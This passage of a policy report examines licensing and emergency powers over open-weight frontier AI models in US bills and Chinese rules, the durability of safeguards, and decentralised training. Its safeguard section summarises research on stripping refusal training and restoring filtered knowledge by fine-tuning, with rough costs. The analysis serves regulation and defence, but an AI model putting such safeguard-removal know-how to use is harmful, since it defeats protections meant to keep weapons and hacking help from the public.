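These limits prevent an official from stalling a product indefinitely. They suit a closed model, which a company can withdraw for 90 days and then restore. For open weights, an order is useful only if it comes before the upload, and the bill does not guarantee that the Secretary will know about the release in time. A developer may publish its report "before or when" it deploys the model, so the first official notice could appear at the same time as the weights.

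The government would get more warning from the largest companies. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed verification organisation, which can inspect its records at any time and must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies meet both thresholds. An open-weight developer that spends $2 billion would have an annual audit but no verifier with a duty to warn the Secretary.

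The regulator could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, perhaps because its developer had distilled it from a larger one, only Congress could bring it under the law.

Trahan revised the bill in November. The original would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, whereas the revision would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill still has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. None of the changes deals specifically with open weights.

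#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that covered companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

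The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may earn far less than that, however widely people use the model, and a new model may have no earnings from the previous year. If the bill did cover an open-weight developer, the duty to keep a working switch could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, unless the rules limited the duty to copies the developer runs, as SB 1047 did.

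| | Trigger | Who decides | Power to stop a model | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No deployment unless the developer takes part in testing | Open-source release counts as deployment |
| MONITOR | Advanced models | Commerce regulator, using independent verifiers | No release without approval | No reported exception |
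| SAFE (draft) | Frontier models | Commerce Department, using government evaluators | Can block release; emergency halts | No reported exception |
| FRONTIER (as introduced) | More than 10^26 operations | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Counts as deployment; later release of weights may need a new assessment |
| AI Kill Switch | Over $100 million in training cost and $500 million in yearly revenue | Department of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown orders | Revenue test would miss many free models |

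#### Other proposals

Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models. Their September draft combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license AI companies as well as their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new authority. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a group of volunteers who train a model together would need a charter or who would apply for it.

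The prospects for all these bills are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports new state proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

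### Approval without a statute

The Trump administration already reviews some models before release. The order that set up these reviews was issued a few days before 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Executive Order 14409 makes the reviews voluntary and states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

In practice the government has had more influence than that suggests. It delayed OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In August five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On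 Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

A voluntary review can delay a launch because the company controls the date and has reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It may want federal contracts, for instance, or fear stricter rules. Refusing a review would risk much less for a small laboratory with no federal business, and nothing for an anonymous group.

The reviews reportedly leave out open-weight models. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a company can withdraw a closed model if the reviewers miss something but can't recall published weights. The omission fits the administration's wider policy, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights. Including open-weight models would also be difficult in practice, because many of the strongest come from Chinese developers who have little reason to submit to an American review.

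The FRONTIER Act could limit this informal power. Under the bill as introduced, its emergency orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that faced informal pressure on those grounds could demand a written order, with a time limit and a hearing. That would make the government more accountable, but it would also remove a way to delay a dangerous open release when officials have suspicions but not yet enough evidence for a finding.

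### China approves the service

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to pass a security assessment and register if their service is open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to most general chatbots. The procedure is legally a filing but works much like a licence, since a company cannot safely launch until the authorities accept its application.

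Under a technical standard from early 2024, applicants need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers in a sample of 1,000 should be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so the test is a poor measure of whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

The Measures do not apply to an organisation that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Moonshot therefore needs approval to offer a public chatbot there, but probably not to post weights on a foreign repository. If another company downloads the weights and builds a public service in China, that company needs approval. The 2024 standard also called for businesses that build on someone else's model to choose one that the authorities had already accepted.

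Under this approach, officials do not have to recall a file. They can close an unapproved chatbot or act against its operator, even though the same weights remain available elsewhere. The approach has almost no effect on someone who runs the model at home, and it does not protect foreigners who download Chinese weights. China's system therefore controls what large numbers of people can conveniently use, whereas an American licence aimed at catastrophic misuse would have to address what one capable person could do in private.

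### One licence, three models

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law that bars anyone from releasing a frontier model without approval. The regulator can later suspend the approval, order the developer to recall the model, or order a shutdown.

#### A closed service

A company applies for a licence to offer a new model through its website and API. The regulator tests the model together with its filters and approves it on condition that the company watches for dangerous use, reports serious incidents and keeps the ability to withdraw the model.

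Three months later, a researcher finds a way to get the model to provide detailed help with a biological weapon. The regulator suspends the approval, and the company turns off the model within hours. The company can then add a filter or retrain the model and apply again. The suspension stops further use, but it disrupts customers and does not undo any help the model has already given.

Suspending a closed model works only while the company has the only copies of the weights. If somebody has stolen them, a suspension applies to the official service but leaves the stolen copies running. A regulator that approves a closed model should therefore examine the company's security as well as the model's behaviour.

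#### A planned open-weight release

The same company now asks to publish the weights. Downloaders can leave out the company's filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the regulator has to run different tests to find out what the model can do after a capable person has spent some time and money altering it. How well safeguards inside the weights resist such changes is a separate technical question, but the regulator can at least try to break them before it decides.

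The company must also be able to meet the conditions before the upload, for example by testing the model more or removing hazardous material from the training data.

Suppose the regulator approves the release, 10,000 people download the weights, and the researcher finds the same weakness. The regulator's remaining powers now achieve much less:

- **Suspension** makes the company take down its download page and stop its own service, but the 10,000 copies remain.
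- **Recall** gets the company to ask people to delete their copies. Businesses that worry about liability may do so. Somebody who wants a biological weapon will not.
- **Shutdown** works on the machines the company runs. A daily fine cannot make the company switch off anything else, so the law would have to say what counts as doing enough.

Such orders are still worth issuing. They warn legitimate users, and pressure on the hosts of a very large model could sharply reduce its use. But no order to the developer can undo the release.

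When a group trains a model together, every contributor may already hold a complete copy of the weights before anyone applies to publish them. In that case, the regulator would have to approve the training run itself, or at least check the model during training.

#### A modified copy already in circulation

Finally, a stranger fine-tunes the published model to remove its refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym. Nobody has applied for a licence, and the copy is already public when the regulator learns about it.

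The law must first specify whether an altered copy is a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the altered copy still seems to be a frontier model, because the computation count includes the original training run. But the stranger who altered it is probably not a frontier developer, as under the state laws, because the fine-tuning took so little computation. The Secretary can issue emergency orders only against frontier developers, so an order could reach the original company, which does not control the copy, but probably not the stranger who does.

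A draft transparency statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball instead treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the modified version. That puts the duty on the person who made the change and knows what it was. Under a transparency law, the duty could be to write a short statement, but a licensing law with the same rule would require every hobbyist who fine-tuned a model to get official permission.

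Requiring a licence for every modified model would soon overwhelm a regulator. If 1 per cent of the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 had been derived from licensed frontier models, officials would have faced 2,000 applications. Exempting small changes would avoid most of this work, but removing a model's refusals is often a small change, so it would often be exempt too. The regulator would do better to examine the likely modifications once, before it approves the original model, and pursue individual modifiers only when they have done something clearly dangerous and can be found.

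### Is licensing a ban on open frontier models?

Critics of licensing argue that it would in effect ban open frontier models. A regulator has to assume that somebody will remove a published model's safeguards, and a frontier model without safeguards may well be able to help with cyberattacks or weapons. So the regulator would refuse every open release at the frontier, while approving the same models if they were offered as closed services.

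Officials' incentives make this more likely. Everyone will know who approved a model that later contributes to a disaster, but few people will notice when officials refuse a harmless one and researchers and small businesses never get to use it.

A simple calculation shows how much difference irreversibility makes. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious danger that testers have missed, h the harm it would do each month, and t the number of months people can use it after release. The expected harm is:

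E = p × h × t

Suppose p is 2 per cent and the danger comes to light after one month. If the model is closed, the company then withdraws it, so t is 1 and the expected harm is 0.02h. Copies of an open model might stay in use for two years, which makes t 24 and the expected harm 0.48h. A regulator that applied the same limit of 0.02h to both could accept the open release only if p were below about 0.083 per cent.

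That is a demanding standard, but better tests could meet it. An extra test that caught 96 of every 100 dangerous models, and never flagged a safe one, would reduce p from 2 per cent to about 0.082 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a licence need not be a ban in principle. Present tests may be nowhere near that good, however, and a licence becomes a ban if nobody can produce enough evidence to satisfy the regulator.

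Supporters of licensing can also reply that the regulator would judge dangerous abilities, which not every large model has. A developer might show that its model is poor at biology even after fine-tuning, or that it gives an attacker little beyond what a search engine provides. The regulator would then refuse only dangerous models, whose publication the law is meant to stop. This reply is convincing only if the law sets a clear standard. If the regulator could refuse anything that "seems" dangerous, developers of open models would not know whether they could publish until they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

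Refusing to license an open model prevents much less harm if an equally capable one is already available to download, because attackers can use that instead. The FRONTIER Act only partly allows for this. It excludes information that people can get in a similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's weights. This rule stops developers from using each release to justify the next, but it could also make the government block a model whose publication would change very little.

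Another reply is that a licence can delay an open release without permanently forbidding it. A company could offer a closed service for a year, fix the weaknesses that users find, and then apply to publish the weights. By then, developers would have had time to repair software flaws that the model can exploit, and the model might no longer be among the most capable. The delay would also change the calculation above, because a year of experience should lower p and an older model should stay useful to attackers for less time.

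Delaying a release would deny outside researchers early access to the weights, which they need for some kinds of safety research, and would keep small companies dependent on a few large suppliers for longer. Closed companies could sell their newest models while open competitors waited. An open-weight developer that earns money by attracting users early might not survive the delay.

The critics are probably right that a licence would, for now, act as a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models, because today's tests would rarely let a careful regulator justify a release that nobody can withdraw. They are less persuasive about open-weight models in general, because most fall far below 10^26 FLOP and none of the bills with that threshold would require approval for them. Leaving aside whether free-speech law would allow such a ban, the bigger danger is a threshold that stays fixed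 while training becomes cheaper. A model that was exceptional in 2026 could be ordinary by 2029 and still need a licence. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to review its threshold every two years. A licensing law would need a similar rule, along with a deadline for officials to approve a release or give specific reasons for refusing it.

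## Do safety measures survive when anyone can modify the model?

Most safety measures do not survive once people can download a model and change it. Filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies, and people can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects a model for much longer, but someone with suitable data can still teach it that material for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A regulator who has to approve an open-weight release should therefore test the model after skilled people have tried to modify it. If the modified model is dangerous, the regulator has good reason to refuse the release, but passing the test does not guarantee that the model will stay safe.

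### Safeguards around a model and inside it

A closed model's filters are separate programs that check each request and answer, and its monitoring and account bans depend on the company's staff. None of these safeguards comes with the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them.

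Government testers already allow for this difference. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American AI institutes compared its hacking ability with that of closed American models. TechInformed reports that they tested the closed models with their outer safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best of these models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. But according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

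Safeguards inside a model are part of its weights, so every copy starts with them. The most common is refusal training, which people can undo easily because it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users can also weaken it by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes damaged a model's safeguards, and standard tests didn't detect the damage. To make safeguards last longer, researchers have tried training models to resist later changes and keeping dangerous knowledge out of them from the start.

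### Training a model to resist change

Unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it performs badly on a dangerous subject. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. Some methods also simulate tampering during training to make the model harder to change.

Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance by how much fine-tuning it withstands. In each fine-tuning step, a program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Safeguards tend to look stronger in the papers that introduce them than when other researchers attack them. Casper and colleagues found that even the best had lasted only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders. The longer-lasting safeguards usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

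### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the leading experiment on the other approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For others, a program first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This strict filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering in this version used just under 1 per cent of the training computation.

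The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

To test how long this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not make the filtered models any better at the dangerous subject. This is an advantage for open-weight models, because most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to remove its safeguards.

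Against a determined attacker, the protection is less impressive. By the rule of thumb, the whole attack took:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.06 per cent of the original training, far below the one-third threshold at which EU guidelines make a modifier responsible. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a run would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the data.

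Getting the data may be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, and its makers had spent over $200,000 on it and the related tests. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. But only one person has to do this work, because once they upload the restored model, everyone else can download it.

#### When the prompt contains the missing knowledge

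A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI system write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They then asked the models these questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

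It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A model without background knowledge may also be worse at finding the right paper. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of AI, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would still limit a model that can search the web.

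### The experiments of 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which does less damage to neighbouring subjects. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th.

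Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as it did after unlearning. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure, so it is hard to know which figure would apply to a new model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. These totals are not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because they are based on how well the model predicts medical articles, not how well it answers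 questions. On medical questions, suppression had lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the longest attacks.

Another method puts knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology or cybersecurity, into separate modules during training. The developer can then delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

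The least encouraging result comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of words. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of these sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the difficulty of obtaining data that may protect a language model. The researchers conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

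In several of these studies, filtering removed more ability from larger models, which is promising for frontier models. The evidence on how hard the knowledge is to restore is mixed. With increasing model size, restoring it took a smaller share of the original training in Rathi and Radford's models but a larger share in the protein models. All these models are very small by commercial standards. Training a *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American laws and bills.

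Filtering probably works best for precise knowledge found in a limited set of documents. It has done little to stop models from producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, neither of which takes special expertise. Hacking is a difficult intermediate case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried this approach on a commercial model in October 2026. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5 per cent. The measures cut the score by only about a tenth, and the model still outperformed its predecessor.

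One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot reused an existing base model, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, identifies as the one behind Kimi K3. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training data and the practice tasks, but anything the base model had already learned about hacking would have remained. Moonshot also kept the model's general coding skills, which are useful for attacks too.

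Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a developer could keep this promise and still publish the best hacking model that anyone can download. The two scores also do not show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

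### What a regulator could test

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the common objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is a good argument for requiring safeguards, but it does not justify testing only the version the developer intends to publish. Under the bills that would require approval, a regulator could reasonably ask for four further tests:

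- Run the model with all outer filters switched off.
- Have specialists fine-tune it to restore dangerous abilities, with a fixed budget for computing, data and staff time.
- Give it relevant documents and a search tool, both before and after that fine-tuning.
- Fine-tune and compress it for ordinary purposes, to find out whether the safeguards fail by accident.

The specialists' test has a precedent in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, for which the company reported results of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of no other such case at the frontier. The regulator should choose the specialists itself, because outsiders have often broken defences that looked strong in their makers' tests.

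It should also ask what the developer filtered out and whether an unfiltered version exists for comparison. Moonshot had one, so testers could have measured how much work it took to raise the published model from 81 per cent to 90.5. For most frontier models, training a second version only for the test would be far too expensive, so testers would have to compare the modified model with other models already public.

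The testing budget should reflect what a capable attacker might spend, and computing is likely to be the smallest part of it. Testers who had to build their own dataset might conclude that an attack costs tens of thousands of dollars, but that estimate would be far too high if somebody later published a similar dataset. Computing would also get cheaper and attack methods would improve while the published weights stayed the same, so a model that passed in 2026 might fail the same test two years later.

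Specialists can only show that a safeguard resists the attacks they try. It may still fail against another kind of modification, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that stronger attacks on their own models probably exist. Most tests also use harmless questions in place of dangerous work, so the scores do not prove whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a small team restores a serious ability in a week for $1,000, the regulator knows that others could do the same and has strong grounds to refuse release. If the team does not succeed, the regulator knows only that one team, with one budget, did not find a way.

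## Can a powerful model be trained with no central developer?

Nobody has yet trained a frontier model without a central developer. Groups of strangers have trained useful language models over ordinary internet connections, but each well-documented run had an organisation behind it. The largest of these runs used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU's heavier duties begin. But decentralised training is growing fast, and could pass the law's fixed thresholds well before it catches up with the leading AI companies.

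### Why training normally happens in one place

A developer trains a large model on thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. At each step, every group calculates an adjustment to the model's weights. The groups must then average their adjustments before the next step to keep their copies identical.

An adjustment contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, every exchange involves:

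(70 × 10^9) × 2 bytes = 140 GB

A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 GB a second, so sending this much takes 1,120 seconds, or nearly 19 minutes. The chips can do little in the meantime. Home connections are usually much slower. The research group Epoch AI works out an extreme case in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025): at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years.

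Data centres avoid the delay with special cabling. According to Avraham and colleagues, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens.

A single site also makes breakdowns easier to handle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Each time, Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. That doesn't work with volunteers, whose computers may disconnect every few minutes without warning.

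### How strangers can train a model together

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, a method from 2023 in which the groups exchange updates much less often. All of them start from the same weights, θ. Each then trains alone for many steps and ends with slightly different weights, θ_r. It calculates the change:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

The groups exchange only these changes, and each of them computes the same new starting point:

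θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_R) / R

Here R is the number of groups and α sets how far the weights move. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of all the groups' weights. The next round of separate training starts from the new weights.

DiLoCo's developers found that groups could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Groups can also compress what they send, for example by using half a byte per parameter instead of 2 bytes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an exchange then shrinks to 35 GB and takes 280 seconds. Spread over 500 steps, that is:

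280 / 500 = 0.56 seconds per step

The average cost has fallen by a factor of 2,000. A training step for a model of this size may take far longer than half a second. In Covenant-72B, each step took about 40 seconds, so a delay of 0.56 seconds would hardly matter.

Real runs are more complicated because participants have to receive updates as well as send them. In Covenant-72B, they exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, storing each in 2 bits. It kept the rest and added them to its next update so that small changes could build up instead of being lost. Lidin and colleagues report that 20 minutes of training needed about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working roughly 94 per cent of the time.

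Adding participants makes training less efficient, even with faster connections. Based on its reading of the research, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run to reach the same quality. A decentralised model that barely exceeded 10^25 FLOP could therefore be considerably weaker than a centrally trained model that used the same amount of computation.

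DiLoCo also requires each participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Agora avoids this by splitting the model's layers across machines, as Petals does. It compresses the intermediate results that pass between machines about a hundredfold. This approach suits large models well, because as layers get wider, the computing work grows faster than the data to send.

Decentralisation is easier still in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Many computers can run the model to produce attempts while a smaller group updates the weights. The attempts can come from a version that is a few updates old, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

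### What the real runs achieved

The table gives the four main runs that trained a model from scratch, with FLOP figures from the rule of thumb.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of chips; approval needed | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience | Nous Research, on its Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approval needed | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
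| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in all, up to 20 per round; open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, using Agora | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines; open to anyone | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Even Covenant-72B used only about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin.

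Its quality was respectable but not close to the frontier. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. The model did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, although it used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which scored 32.7 per cent.

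Pluralis-8B is more impressive for how it was trained than for its size. Machines joined the training run 669 times and left it 607 times, yet the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional data centre would have.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, makes a rival claim to the record. It says that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it had developed with China Mobile, and that it has begun to retrain the model publicly. The parameter count alone does not make this the larger run, because computation also depends on the number of training tokens. A model of that size trained on a tenth of Covenant-72B's tokens would have needed less than a sixth of Covenant-72B's computation.

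At a conference in September 2026, a team called Chutes announced a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards, at a reported cost of $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The source is a press release, which is weak evidence of what the model can do, but hobbyists could afford small training runs at around that price.

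### How far could this grow?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year recently for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

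Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade. The techniques could probably support much larger runs, but the organisers would have to find enough computers. Covenant AI's network was working at about one 300th of the speed of a leading data centre. Two earlier projects suggest how much further such networks could grow:

- **Folding@home** used computers lent by volunteers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, 100 days of work would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
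- **Bitcoin** pays people to run specialised machines, worth about $30 billion in total. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The large gap between those figures is probably due to payment. Folding@home relied on unpaid volunteers, and a training network that did the same might exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold but not the American 10^26. To use much more computing power than that, it would probably have to pay participants, and someone would have to design and fund the payments. Large networks may therefore be more likely than small ones to have an identifiable organiser.

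The legal thresholds are also much closer than the frontier, because they do not rise as frontier models grow. If the largest decentralised run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, which was reported in March 2026, it would reach 10^25 FLOP around spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Those dates may well be too early, because Pluralis-8B and the Chutes run both came later and were far smaller, and one record-breaking run is a weak basis for a forecast. Even at 10-fold a year, a decentralised run would reach 10^26 by mid-2028.

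### A company's own sites are a different case

Large AI companies spread a single training run across their own sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres. It also quotes an industry analyst's estimate that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion for fibre-optic cables to connect its sites.

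People often call it decentralised training when one company spreads the work across several buildings, but this hardly changes the legal position. The company still chooses the data, controls every machine and knows how much computation the run has used. The AI Act and the American laws count the computation used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting the work between ten buildings doesn't change the total. Training by strangers is harder to regulate because different people may choose the data, control the machines and know how much computation was used.

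### Who is the developer of a jointly trained model?

The European Commission usually treats the coordinator of a collaborative as the provider, but under its guidelines the collaborative itself may be the provider, depending on the facts. In both cases, the Commission assumes that different people or organisations develop the model for the collaborative, which then places it on the market.

Under this guideline, someone who only lends computing power is unlikely to be a provider. A related example in the guidelines supports this reading. If one company develops a model on behalf of another, and the second company places it on the market, only the second is the provider. A volunteer who lends a graphics card is in much the same position as the first company, but has far less influence over the model.

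The guideline does not define a coordinator. The Act's definition of a provider gives most weight to whoever releases the model under their name. It also makes sense to ask who chose the data, wrote the software, paid the participants and decided when the model was finished. In the real networks, the answer is mostly a single organisation.

#### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's team selected and prepared the training data, and stored it online for participants to download. It developed the training software and published the finished weights under an Apache licence. During the run, the team extended the training schedule when fewer people took part than expected, and reduced the size of each update when the model's progress later slowed.

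Payment was less centralised, because participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. The validator tested whether each update made the model better at predicting text. If an update helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the participant got a negative score, which discouraged participants from copying each other's work.

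Covenant AI later left Bittensor after a dispute over who controlled the network. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding far more power than the network's public image suggested and, among other things, of suspending payments to Covenant AI's parts of the network. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation. If the allegations were true, someone at Bittensor could have cut off a training project's funding, which a regulator would want to know. Covenant AI would still be the likelier provider of the model, because it ran the training and released the weights.

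#### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

INTELLECT-1 had an identifiable developer. Prime Intellect approved the participants, and the model is on Hugging Face under the company's name. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that the company has raised more than $150 million and has over $100 million in annualised revenue. That revenue is about a fifth of the threshold for a "large" developer in California or New York, so the company would not qualify as one even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

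It is less clear who coordinated Consilience. Nous Research set up the Psyche network and developed the method for compressing updates, but the Psyche Foundation's account published the weights, so either could be the coordinator. This split is common in blockchain projects, where a company often writes the software and a foundation looks after the network. A regulator would have to find out which of them made the decisions, and might reasonably start with the organisation named on the release.

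#### Counting the computation

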